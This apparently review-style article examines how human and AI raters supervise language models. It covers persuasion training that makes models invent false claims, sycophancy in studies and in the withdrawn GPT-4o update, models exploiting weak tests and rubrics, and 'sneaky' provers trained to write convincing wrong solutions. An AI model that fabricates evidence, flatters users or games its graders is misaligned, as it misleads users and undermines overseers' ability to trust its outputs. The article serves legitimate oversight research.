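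With openly available models, this increased the average change in opinion by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. With commercial models, which their developers had already trained extensively, the gain was only about 0.6 points. Across the experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues had told the models to persuade, so the loss of accuracy was not a side effect of asking for helpful answers. Still, people changed their minds more in response to less accurate arguments, and picking the best of a dozen drafts is a weaker form of optimization than training the model itself.

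*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment that trained the model itself, using changes in a simulated listener's beliefs as the reward. On one set of test cases with a stubborn listener, the model invented about one claim per exchange before training and more than six after 100 training steps. It used false information in 73% of cases after training with a neutral listener and in nearly all cases after training with a stubborn one. Training with a listener who is harder to convince may therefore lead a model to invent more evidence, unless the listener can also check it. The tests involved no people, so they don't show whether people would have believed the invented claims.

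### What raters reward besides correctness

These failures occur only if raters like something other than correctness. Wen and colleagues cite three studies from 2023 in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive (Hosking and others), long (Kabir and others) or agreeable (Sharma and others). In a fourth study they cite, Singhal and others trained a model on votes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and its answers became longer and worse.

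More recent studies have examined whether raters prefer agreement. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected replies to 1,404 requests for personal advice in three collections of ratings. The preferred replies were more emotionally validating and used more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's assumptions without question. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) also found that preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the gap was often largest where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Preferring agreement isn't a mistake when the user is right, so the pressure towards flattery in these collections looks real but uneven.

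People also chose agreeable models after trying the alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, and 54.6% picked the sycophantic one to continue with. Those who did were especially likely to say it understood them best, but they were not significantly more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

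*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes engaging with somebody's view from deferring to it. It reports that people preferred answers rewritten to be more receptive, even when they did not sympathise with the person asking. Answer length did not explain this, since the estimated preference for rewrites of human answers was 1.00 before the researchers adjusted for length and 0.99 afterwards. When the person asking was in the wrong, the preference was 1.17 for rewrites of human answers but only 0.28 for rewrites of AI answers. Some of people's apparent preference for flattery may therefore be a preference for being heard, which a model could satisfy without giving up accuracy.

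In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a recent OpenAI model. One had no special instructions, one was told to put accuracy before agreement, and two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. All four scored between 53% and 55% on ordinary knowledge questions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up correct 81.9% of the time, the version without special instructions 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

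Two hundred people then each discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, they gave the accuracy-first version an average of 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, against 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. A developer who chose between the versions by these ratings would reject the one that best resisted pressure to give wrong answers. But the ratings would give the developer no reason to prefer extra flattery, because neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one.

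The instructions changed the model's tone as well as how often it agreed, so people may have disliked how the accuracy-first version expressed disagreement. Naveed and Fain also measured accuracy on factual questions but collected ratings in discussions of policies on which reasonable people disagree, so the people who gave the low ratings were not choosing between a right answer and a wrong one.

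## Observation: who rates deployed models and what has gone wrong

Most public information about the people who rate commercial models comes from leaked documents, interviews with contractors and developers' own accounts of their mistakes. These sources describe the conditions in which people rate real products, but rarely what developers did with the ratings.

### Rating conversations for OpenAI

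Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, for the news site 404 Media, that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. A contractor reads what the user wrote, sometimes with a summary of how that user has used the chatbot before. The contractor then summarises what they think the user wants, and rates and critiques several ChatGPT replies. International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* reports that the scores run from 1 to 7. InstructGPT's contractors also had to work out what customers meant, and the summaries of a user's history should make that easier.

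Under OpenAI's guide for these raters, replies should give "helpful and accurate assistance", but the raters don't check most facts. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* reports that they flag only obvious mistakes and mainly look for flattery, patronising language, too many emojis and invented personal experience, such as "as a chef, I like to". Tom's Hardware infers that other teams check accuracy separately. That would be sensible, since raters can notice flattery without medical training. But a subtle factual error doesn't lower a reply's score at this stage, so OpenAI would have to catch it elsewhere and count that check heavily enough to outweigh a high score for style.

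One contractor described the work as largely repetitive and paying more than $50 an hour, with guidelines that change often and sometimes contradict one another. If a reply deserves a 6 under one month's guidelines and a 4 under the next month's, a reward model trained on both sets of scores learns a mixture of the two standards.

Eight days later, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that some contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to do the rating. OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom review the others' work. The reviewers look for repetitive wording, telltale punctuation and very fast work. They can't use AI-detection software, which their instructions describe as unreliable, or the writing tool Grammarly. One contractor admitted using AI as "a little boost". Another, who had worked on models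 for various companies, sometimes chose replies at random or deliberately picked the worst.

A few saboteurs do little damage. If 95% of raters pick the better of two replies 70% of the time, and the other 5% always pick the worse one, the better reply still wins 66.5% of the comparisons. Raters who secretly consult a chatbot could do more harm because they may all repeat the same mistake. If half the raters follow the same chatbot and it picks the worse reply, the better one wins only 35% of the comparisons, even if the other half still choose it 70% of the time. A well-tested assistant might improve ratings, but when raters use one secretly, the developer doesn't know which ratings came from a chatbot.

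Cox's second report draws on internal documents and four anonymous contractors. One said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught, which is an impression rather than a count. The reports show that these things happen but not how often, and people with complaints may be more willing to talk to a journalist.

### Google's rules on time and expertise

Contractors who rate Google's chatbot Gemini used to skip questions they weren't qualified to judge. Android Authority quotes the old instruction, which applied to raters without "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". In an example from Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*, a contractor with no scientific background could skip a specialised question about cardiology.

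In late 2024, Google stopped letting contractors who rated Gemini's answers skip prompts outside their expertise, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. Contractors now had to rate the parts they understood and add a note saying they didn't know the subject. They could still skip a prompt if a lot of information was missing, or if the content was harmful and required a special consent form. One contractor objected that the change could reduce accuracy, because prompts a rater didn't understand would no longer go to people with more expertise.

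Google answered that the ratings don't directly affect its algorithms. It later added, in a statement quoted in Digitpatrox's *Google’s contractors told to evaluate Gemini responses outside their expertise*, that raters also give useful feedback on style and format. Somebody who knows nothing about the heart can indeed tell whether an answer is badly organised. The notes could also help by giving Google a reason to discount particular ratings, but only when raters recognise the gaps in their knowledge. A rater who wrongly thinks they have understood a fluent answer about cardiology won't add a note.

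Raters have also had little time. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), a blog post that reproduces a newspaper investigation, describes a rater whose time limit fell from 30 minutes to 15. In that time, the rater had to read, fact-check and score about 500 words. If reading takes three minutes and the text makes 20 factual claims, the rater has 36 seconds to check each one. The newspaper interviewed ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a contracting firm that supplies Google with thousands of raters, so other teams may have had more time.

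Some of these raters are highly educated. According to a *Wired* report quoted on Slashdot, Google's "super raters" needed a master's degree or a doctorate, and typically included writers, teachers and people from creative fields. But an advanced degree in one field, such as literature, is little help with questions in an unrelated one, such as cardiology.

### The market for experts

Developers now also pay people to judge work in their own profession. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) reported that the company Mercor was paying doctors and lawyers to train models, and that OpenAI was reportedly working with former investment bankers and with music students at Juilliard. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* lists many more occupations, including litigators, air traffic controllers and improv actors. Mercor told CBS News that the jobs it recruits for pay $105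 an hour on average. A psychiatry expert can earn up to $350, while "generalists", whose duties include checking AI search results for errors, earn $50.

Gold reported in *This doctor is training AI to do her job* in February 2026 that Mercor had tens of thousands of experts and paid them more than $1 million a day. At Mercor's average rate, $1 million pays for about 9,500 hours of work. Software engineers were in highest demand, followed by experts in finance, medicine and law. An analyst at the research firm PitchBook valued the industry at $17 billion or more.

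This market has not replaced cheaper labour. Futurism describes a vast remote workforce, often in poorer countries such as Kenya and the Philippines, that is typically overworked and underpaid. Professionals also don't always use their skills. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, one journalist who checks AI-generated videos for visual faults says he isn't using journalism skills at all.

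Job listings show what developers will pay for expertise, but not how accurately the experts judge. Researchers have measured that in separate experiments. CBS News found that listings usually don't name the developer and that workers have to sign non-disclosure agreements. If a new model gives better medical advice than the last one, an outsider can't tell how much of the improvement came from doctors' ratings, because the developer may also have used a larger model, different data or a new training method.

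### How a rubric reuses an expert's judgment

Mercor's experts often write a rubric, a list of what a good answer should or shouldn't contain, after consulting other specialists in their field. They grade the model's answers against it, and the developer trains the model to earn better grades. Gold describes a doctor, Alice Chiao, who bases her questions on cases from her own practice, such as a parent asking whether a child with a fever should see a doctor.

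An invented rubric for that question might look like this:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Asks how old the child is | +2 |
| Lists signs that need urgent care, such as trouble breathing | +5 |
| Explains when to call a doctor if the fever continues | +3 |
| Recommends aspirin, which can cause a rare but serious illness in children | −8 |

A reply that lists the urgent signs and explains when to call a doctor scores 8. Another reply gets the first three items right but recommends aspirin, so it scores 2. A lay rater might well prefer the second reply because it is more complete.

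Once the rubric exists, an AI grader can read each reply, decide which items it meets, and add up the points. Suppose the doctor needs an hour to write the rubric and would need five minutes to judge one reply by hand. Judging 1,000 replies by hand would take 83 hours and cost about $8,750 at Mercor's average rate. With a reliable grader, the developer pays the doctor $105 for the rubric, plus the cost of running the grader. The grader also needs less medical knowledge than the doctor, since it is easier to recognise that a reply recommends aspirin than to know why that matters.

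However, the doctor has to think of possible mistakes when writing the rubric. A reply that meets all the positive items but gives a dangerous dose of another medicine still gets full marks. Training then favours replies that satisfy the rubric, whatever else they contain. The doctor might have caught the dangerous dose by reading the reply itself. Developers can look for such replies and add items to the rubric, but somebody qualified has to keep reading samples.

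Whoever compiles a rubric also has to settle disagreements between the people who write it. OpenAI's CoVal dataset is built from rubric items that many people contributed. In the full version, OpenAI kept all the plausibly usable items, including ungrammatical ones, to preserve a wide range of views. For the core version, it used a language model and human reviewers to merge items that meant the same thing, then aimed to keep up to four mutually compatible items per prompt, choosing those with the highest average ratings. The core version gives a grader clearer instructions, but this selection can remove a warning whose importance only a few contributors understood.

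In some fields, experts have no common standard. Mercor hired comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon*, a student humour magazine, to write jokes and rubrics for a model. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Gold that people differ about what is funny and that the company would need experts who understood humour in different places. Raters with more expertise can identify a dangerous dose, but their expertise doesn't determine which audience a joke should please.

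### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people were using in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the updated model flattered users and encouraged impulsive decisions. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged such behaviour. OpenAI explained the failure in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

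ChatGPT's users can mark a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the update added a reward based on those marks. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Adding a useful signal can do this if its weight is too high. Suppose the main reward gives a frank reply one point more than a flattering one, while the thumbs reward gives the flattering reply two points more. Training favours the frank reply if the thumbs reward has less than half the weight of the main one, and the flattering reply if it has more than half, even though the main reward hasn't changed. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real weights.

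The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off and were concerned about its tone. OpenAI had no pre-release test that specifically measured sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against favourable results. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

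The users' approval was weak evidence of safety because it had the same bias as the new reward. People who give a thumbs-up to flattering replies are also likely to prefer a flattering model in a trial. A second measurement helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. The expert testers provided such a check, but OpenAI had no number from them to compare with the trial results.

Users are low-context raters only in some respects. They know better than any contractor what they meant and whether a reply suited them, and OpenAI still considers a thumbs-down a useful sign that something went wrong. But a user who asks whether to leave their job can't yet know whether the advice was good. Their thumbs-up reflects how the reply felt at the time, much like the satisfaction of Liang and colleagues' simulated customers before they learned how their purchases turned out.

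The episode is good evidence that a major developer can train on users' approval, see approval in its tests and still release a model it has to withdraw. It is weaker evidence about how much the thumbs reward contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a comparison that removes only that reward. The results of the controlled experiments on how much people favour flattery are also mixed.

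Part of the remedy has been more human rating. Project Lily's contractors mark replies down for sycophancy, which they can notice easily because the flattery is aimed at someone else. Low-context raters can therefore correct a fault that is visible in the text if the developer tells them to look for it.

### Work that takes hours to judge

Developers increasingly want models to complete whole assignments, not just write chatbot replies that may take a minute to read. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* reports that OpenAI and the data company Handshake AI asked professionals for real spreadsheets, presentations and code repositories. Each file came with the original request, such as a manager's instruction, and the companies preferred complex work that had taken a long time.

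A rater checking a 40,000-word record of an agent's actions would need 20 hours at the pace of the Google rater who had 15 minutes for 500 words. Reading only the finished work is faster, but the rater may miss what the agent did along the way. A programmer reviewing an agent's code also has a lot to check, because a change that looks correct in one file can break something in another. If the agent writes code faster than the programmer can check it, the developer has to hire more reviewers, accept less thorough reviews or use the agent less.

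Research papers are even harder to judge. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents questions from unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both resulting papers. Those researchers had spent far longer on the questions than any hired rater could. Two papers are too few to establish how often agents fail at research, but they show that agents can complete the engineering without producing a good paper, and that judging such a paper well may require a lot of knowledge.

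### Automatic checks and AI graders

For some tasks, developers can replace ratings with a verifiable reward, a training signal from an automatic check. A program can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run a model's code against tests. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described using such rewards to train a model to reason. The check is easy to repeat, and polished writing doesn't affect the result.

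People still have to choose the problems and write the tests. Wen and colleagues' simulated rater was an automatic check, and training on its two easiest tests produced wrong programs that fooled students. Thorough tests are much better, but they still cover only what their writers thought of. A program can pass every test of its output and still be slow, insecure or impossible for another programmer to maintain.

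Most requests have no such check. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers build language models, explains that developers need human feedback because nobody can write a formula for the quality of a reply. DeepSeek used automatic checks for mathematics and code, but for more general requests it relied on reward models meant to capture human preferences.

AI graders do some of this rating. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic replaced human ratings of harmlessness with a model's comparisons of replies against written principles, but kept human ratings of helpfulness. Google may be moving in a similar direction. According to the *Wired* report quoted on Slashdot, internal documents suggest that GlobalLogic was using human raters to train an automated rater. Google had just laid off 200 contractors, and some of those who remained feared that they were training their replacements.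 A grader trained this way would learn the raters' systematic errors, as a reward model does.

People therefore do less of the scoring but still decide what the scores measure. They write the principles, tests and rubrics, compare samples of an AI grader's verdicts with their own, and try out models before release. Outsiders usually can't see how a developer divides a model's training between these methods, so they can't tell how much a released model still depends on low-context raters. A single human mistake can also affect more scores. A doctor who judges 1,000 replies separately may make a few dozen unrelated slips, but one wrong item in the doctor's rubric can distort the score of every reply it applies to.

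## Experiments with expert raters, more time and easier-to-check answers

Developers can try to improve ratings without giving raters an AI assistant. They can hire raters who know the subject, give them more time, divide the work into smaller judgments, or train the model to write answers that are easier to check.

### Experts and skilled outsiders

*GPQA* (Rein and others, 2023) is the standard design for measuring how much expertise helps. People who had doctorates or were studying for them wrote 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other experts in the same field then tried to answer them, as did skilled outsiders from other fields, who could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Experts got 65% right and outsiders got 34%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options.

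The outsiders had plenty of time and access to published facts, so their disadvantage was a lack of knowledge. The researchers wanted questions that a web search wouldn't settle, so the gap is probably smaller on everyday questions. Participants in GPQA also had to find answers rather than judge them. An outsider who can't solve a chemistry problem may still notice that someone else's solution contradicts itself.

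Hiring experts directly addresses raters' lack of knowledge, but the cost rises quickly as questions get harder, because fewer people are qualified to judge them and each judgment takes longer.

### How far experts agree

Open-ended work has no answer key, so researchers often measure how much experts agree. HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations, comes with rubrics like the one for a child with a fever. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a reply met a rubric item. The physicians, usually two per case, disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked 77% of items as met, and two people marking items at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time.

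Replacing a few unusual physicians would hardly reduce the disagreement. Differences in how strict the physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgments, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. The physicians disagreed case by case, mostly about replies that were neither clearly good nor clearly bad. *ClinConsensus* (2026) had groups of 90 and 45 physicians grade the same answers from Chinese medical models. The two groups often differed over plausible replies that omitted something important, such as when a patient needs emergency care.

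Some of this disagreement came from missing context or ambiguous wording, which more than doubled the odds that physicians would split on a HealthBench question. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Giving physicians a fuller description of the patient should therefore help, but only a little, because these two problems explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals from 44 occupations compared finished documents, such as spreadsheets and slide decks, for tasks that take an expert seven hours on average. They agreed with one another 71% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's contractors did on much shorter texts. An automated grader agreed with the professionals 66% of the time.

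Each comparison took the professionals more than an hour. To evaluate one model, OpenAI collected nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, or 1,980. At the $105 an hour that Mercor's recruits earn on average, these would cost over $200,000. Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 judgments for their summarising model. That many expert comparisons would cost over $6 million at the same rate.

A simple model shows what 71% agreement implies. Suppose each expert picks the better of two documents with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

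agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If agreement is 71%, p is about 0.82, so a reward model that always identified the better document would match an individual expert's choice only about 82% of the time. The other 18% is noise, which limits how much a reward model can learn from a single rating, although a majority vote would remove some of it.

The equation has another solution, p = 0.18. Experts who choose the worse document 82% of the time agree with one another exactly as often as experts who choose the better one 82% of the time, so agreement can't establish that experts are right. Nor can agreement with experts establish that an automated grader is right. In a sample of 3,000 HealthBench judgments, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more closely than the physicians agreed with one another (0.707 against 0.681, on a scale that weights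 met and unmet items equally). This suggests that the model has learned the physicians' shared standards, including any mistakes they share.

### The right verdict for the wrong reason

A rater might reject a solution to a dosage problem because it seems long-winded, without noticing that a decimal point is in the wrong place. A test that counts only verdicts would mark the rejection as correct, but training on it teaches the model to be brief, and a shorter solution may contain the same error.

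In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether people and AI models could find the actual error. They collected correct and flawed solutions in several fields, along with experts' notes on the errors in most of the flawed ones. A judge had to say whether a solution was correct and, if not, describe the error. A version of Anthropic's Claude then checked whether the description matched the expert's note. The table gives the human experts' scores and the best score any tested model achieved on each measure. Verdict scores run from 0 to 1 and fall when a judge accepts flawed work or rejects correct work.

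| Material | Verdict, experts | Verdict, best model | Errors found, experts | Errors found, best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions to medical exam questions | 0.55 | 0.94 | 34% | 80% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.89 | 0.97 | 60% | 77% |
| Sentences about US law | 0.91 | 0.90 | 59% | 82% |
| Sentences about surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 85% | 82% |

The programming experts usually judged the arguments correctly, but they identified what was wrong with only 60% of the flawed ones. Recchia and colleagues also selected arguments that reached the right conclusion about a program for the wrong reasons. Experts found the flaw in 26% of these, and the best model found it in 40%.

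The medical result is more worrying for developers who rely on expertise, because the best model far outperformed the human. Accepting every solution unread would have earned a verdict score of 0.44, not much below the human's 0.55. However, the human score came from a single clinician, and the researchers had chosen difficult questions. Several clinicians together might have done better. The figures for errors found may also be too low, because two experts can describe the same mistake so differently that Claude doesn't match the descriptions. Recchia and colleagues suggest this partly explains the low scores on the programming arguments.

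### Marking each error

Developers can make raters look for the actual error by asking them to mark the sentence that contains it. The mark also gives the model more specific feedback than a single low score for a long answer, because it identifies which sentence to change.

The law and surgery results in the table come from this kind of marking, in which experts labelled each sentence as correct or flawed and explained any flaws. A majority of three clinicians found 85% of the errors in the surgery sentences, compared with 34% for the lone clinician on the exam questions. But the questions and the number of clinicians also differed, so the comparison doesn't show that sentence-by-sentence marking improved accuracy.

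*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and others, 2023) provides better evidence that detailed marks make a more useful training signal. People labelled the individual steps of a model's solutions to maths problems. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and used it to pick one of many solutions to each new problem. It picked a correct solution 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right. The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so the labels may not account for the whole difference. The final answers were also checked automatically, so the experiment didn't compare detailed human marks with a single human score.

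Marking directs raters' attention but doesn't give them knowledge they lack. A rater without legal training would still fail to mark the clause that limits the builder's liability. The work also grows at least in proportion to the length of the text, because somebody has to consider every sentence. In FindTheFlaws, for example, 220 surgery solutions contained 2,383 sentences to label.

### Splitting a long task

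Some outputs are too long for anyone to judge in one sitting. OpenAI tried dividing the task into smaller parts in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu and others, 2021). A model summarised short passages of a book, then summarised those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. Raters could judge each summary against the text it condensed, without reading the whole book.

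Suppose a 100,000-word novel is divided into 50 passages of 2,000 words, and the model condenses each to 200 words. The model then divides the resulting 10,000 words into five groups, condenses each group, and combines those five summaries into one. Checking the result takes 56 separate judgments, none of which requires a rater to read more than 2,000 words of source text. The total reading is slightly more than the length of the novel, but many people can share it, and developers can train on a sample of the judgments.

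The finished summaries matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of books. With this method, a rater who sees only chapter 2 can't tell that the summary should have kept a seemingly trivial detail that explains a murder in chapter 20. Losses also accumulate across levels, so if each of three levels keeps an essential fact 95% of the time, the final summary contains it 86% of the time.

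Splitting an answer into parts mainly helps when raters lack time, although developers can also send a technical part to a specialist. The work of rating grows roughly in proportion to the answer's length if raters can judge the parts separately, but much faster if the parts depend on one another. A program with 50 files has 1,225 pairs of files, and a bug may appear only when two particular files interact.

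### More time for each judgment

There is little direct evidence on how much giving raters more time improves their ratings of AI outputs, though it seems the simplest remedy. The closest recent experiment tested a related skill. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to write a reasoned decision on a civic question, using a set of documents of uneven reliability. People who worked without a chatbot, or got one only for the last third of the session, wrote better essays and remembered more of the documents when they had 30 minutes.

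People who had a chatbot from the start gained little from the extra time. Raters who secretly hand their work to a chatbot might also gain little from a longer time limit. People's assessments of their own thinking barely differed between the conditions, so raters may not be good at telling when they need more time.

Extra time may matter less with short texts. In *Howzat?* (2024), judges compared pairs of hints for beginner programmers, and the faster judges were not noticeably less consistent. They may still have been inaccurate, since a person can apply a poor standard consistently. Developers can also get raters to slow down without changing the time limit. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters offered a bonus seemed to spend longer on each item.

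If raters spend longer on each rating, developers get fewer ratings from the same hours of work. For example, 1,000 hours yields 20,000 ratings at three minutes each but only 2,000 at half an hour each. If each doubling of the data adds about 1.1 points of accuracy, as it did for Stiennon and colleagues' reward model, using a tenth as many ratings would lower accuracy by about 3.7 points. The extra 27 minutes per rating would be worthwhile if they made the ratings much more accurate, but not if the raters lacked the knowledge to use the time well.

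The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats this trade-off as unresolved. Its research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, asks whether more time to reflect helps or hurts once you account for the smaller amount of training data, and whether raters should discuss an answer before scoring it. It also notes that people should ideally make very hard choices quickly, as well as very easy ones. GPQA's outsiders illustrate why, since they spent half an hour on each question and still scored close to chance. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, likewise lists limited attention and limited expertise as separate bottlenecks in human supervision.

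### Training models to write checkable answers

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to make answers easier to judge. They first showed that ordinary training can make answers harder to judge. When they rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for solving school maths problems correctly, its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged these solutions less accurately and more slowly than those from before the training.

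The remedy trains a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round has four steps:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover receives a problem and, at random, either a helpful or a sneaky role. In the helpful role it should write a correct solution that convinces the verifier, and in the sneaky role a wrong solution that convinces the verifier.
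3. The prover's reward depends on how its solution scores against its other attempts at the same problem in the same role. If the score is above average, the reward is the amount above average when the answer fits the role, and minus that amount when it doesn't. Any other solution gets −1.
4. The researchers add the prover's new solutions to the training data and train the verifier again from its starting point.

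For example, a helpful-role solution that scores 0.8 above average earns 0.8 if it is correct and −0.8 if it is wrong. A correct solution that the verifier scores as unconvincing still gets −1, so the prover has to be clear as well as right. The sneaky role produces convincing mistakes that ordinary training would fail to catch, and the verifier then learns to reject them.

The researchers tested the results on 75 contractors, who made about 16,000 judgments, each within the same 45-second limit and without calculators or scratch paper. Their accuracy on the helpful solutions improved from round to round. By the end, they judged these solutions as accurately as the starting model's, although the trained prover solved substantially more problems. In a pilot study, ten contractors with a minute per solution found the sneaky solutions harder to detect in later rounds. But they saw the rounds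 in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

Making the model's answers clearer reduced its accuracy, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the prover solved 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only on correctness.

The contractors presumably understood school maths, so they mainly lacked time. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to write for hurried readers, but it doesn't show that outsiders could check a solution in graduate chemistry. The training also needs problems with known answers, which are harder to produce in more advanced subjects and don't exist for unsolved problems. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that clear writing learned on solved problems would carry over to unsolved ones, but they trained on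 only one set of problems and did not test this.

The gap between prover and verifier matters too. Training worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When it had used only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow. Better settings might have fixed both problems, but Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check the work at all. If the same is true of people, the method would stop helping once a model is too far ahead of them.

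### Separating the solution from the explanation

Kim and Lee avoided the legibility tax by dividing the work between two models. One learned only to solve problems, and the other, a translator, rewrote each solution for a small verifier without changing the answer. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and accuracy was 56.9% after translation. When Kim and Lee trained a single model with a method similar to Kirchner and colleagues', it got only 22.3% right.

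The translator has to keep every answer, including the wrong ones, which made up 43% of the solver's output. Kim and Lee therefore penalised the translator for above-average verifier scores whenever the solver was wrong. They ran no tests with people, so it is unclear whether the rewritten solutions help human raters. A translated solution also might not describe how the solver reached its answer. This matters little for a maths problem, where a valid proof is enough, but a rater checking whether an agent deleted a file needs a record of what the agent did.

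Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested whether weaker models could use the reasoning that 12 openly available models write before they answer. They showed the weaker models progressively longer portions of this reasoning and recorded how often those models then reached the right answer. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to help less (a correlation of −0.39). OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but ranked eleventh out of 12 for helpfulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first for helpfulness and third for accuracy, so a capable model can still produce reasoning that weaker models can use.

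The readers in this study were AI models, and people may find different things helpful. The working that helped weak models finish a problem also tended to help them check solutions in maths and logic. This relationship was weaker for solutions that depended on facts, probably because a reader can follow every step of an argument without knowing whether its premises are true.

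## Experiments with AI assistants that gather evidence or point out flaws

Raters have to find the mistakes in an answer even when it is clearly written. An AI assistant can do part of the searching, so the rater only has to decide whether a reported mistake is real. This is usually much easier than finding the mistake. Researchers first tried this with critique models, which read a question and an answer and describe what seems wrong with the answer.

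### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model on human-written critiques of short summaries. They then gave raters a text of roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words and a summary of some aspect of it, and asked them to list every flaw they could find in the summary. Some raters worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt with a click, edit or ignore.

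Assisted raters reported about 50% more flaws than unassisted raters and took hardly any longer. They found flaws in 78% of model-written summaries, up from 54% without assistance, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

Raters who report more flaws may just be accepting false critiques. To test this, the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Assisted raters found the flaw 45% of the time, and unassisted raters found it 27% of the time. The summary writers judged 71% of assisted raters' critiques valid, compared with 73% for unassisted raters, so the extra critiques were about as sound as the others. However, most of the additional flaws that assisted raters found were minor.

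RLHF usually needs raters to choose between two answers rather than list flaws. Saunders and colleagues had first tested critiques on that choice, using the combined choices of five unassisted people as the standard for accuracy. Critiques written by people made a single rater's choices more accurate, but the gain from critiques written by the model was too small to distinguish from chance. This standard was also weak, because it couldn't reveal a mistake that all five people shared.

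The experiments also suggested that a model can sometimes detect a poor summary without being able to identify what is wrong with it. Such a model is of little help to a rater, because a low score without a stated flaw gives them nothing to check.

### CriticGPT and the cost of invented bugs

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) applied the idea to code with a model called CriticGPT. The researchers needed programs with known flaws, so they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written and describe each one. They asked for bugs hard enough that an existing critic missed each in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then rated several critiques of each altered program, and the researchers trained CriticGPT on those ratings with ordinary RLHF.

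In one example from McAleese and colleagues, a program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's version checked only whether the file's path began with those characters, so it would also have opened files in a folder called "/safedir2". CriticGPT identified this flaw. It also commented that opening files in read mode could create vulnerabilities. McAleese and colleagues say this was one of several comments that overstated the problem.

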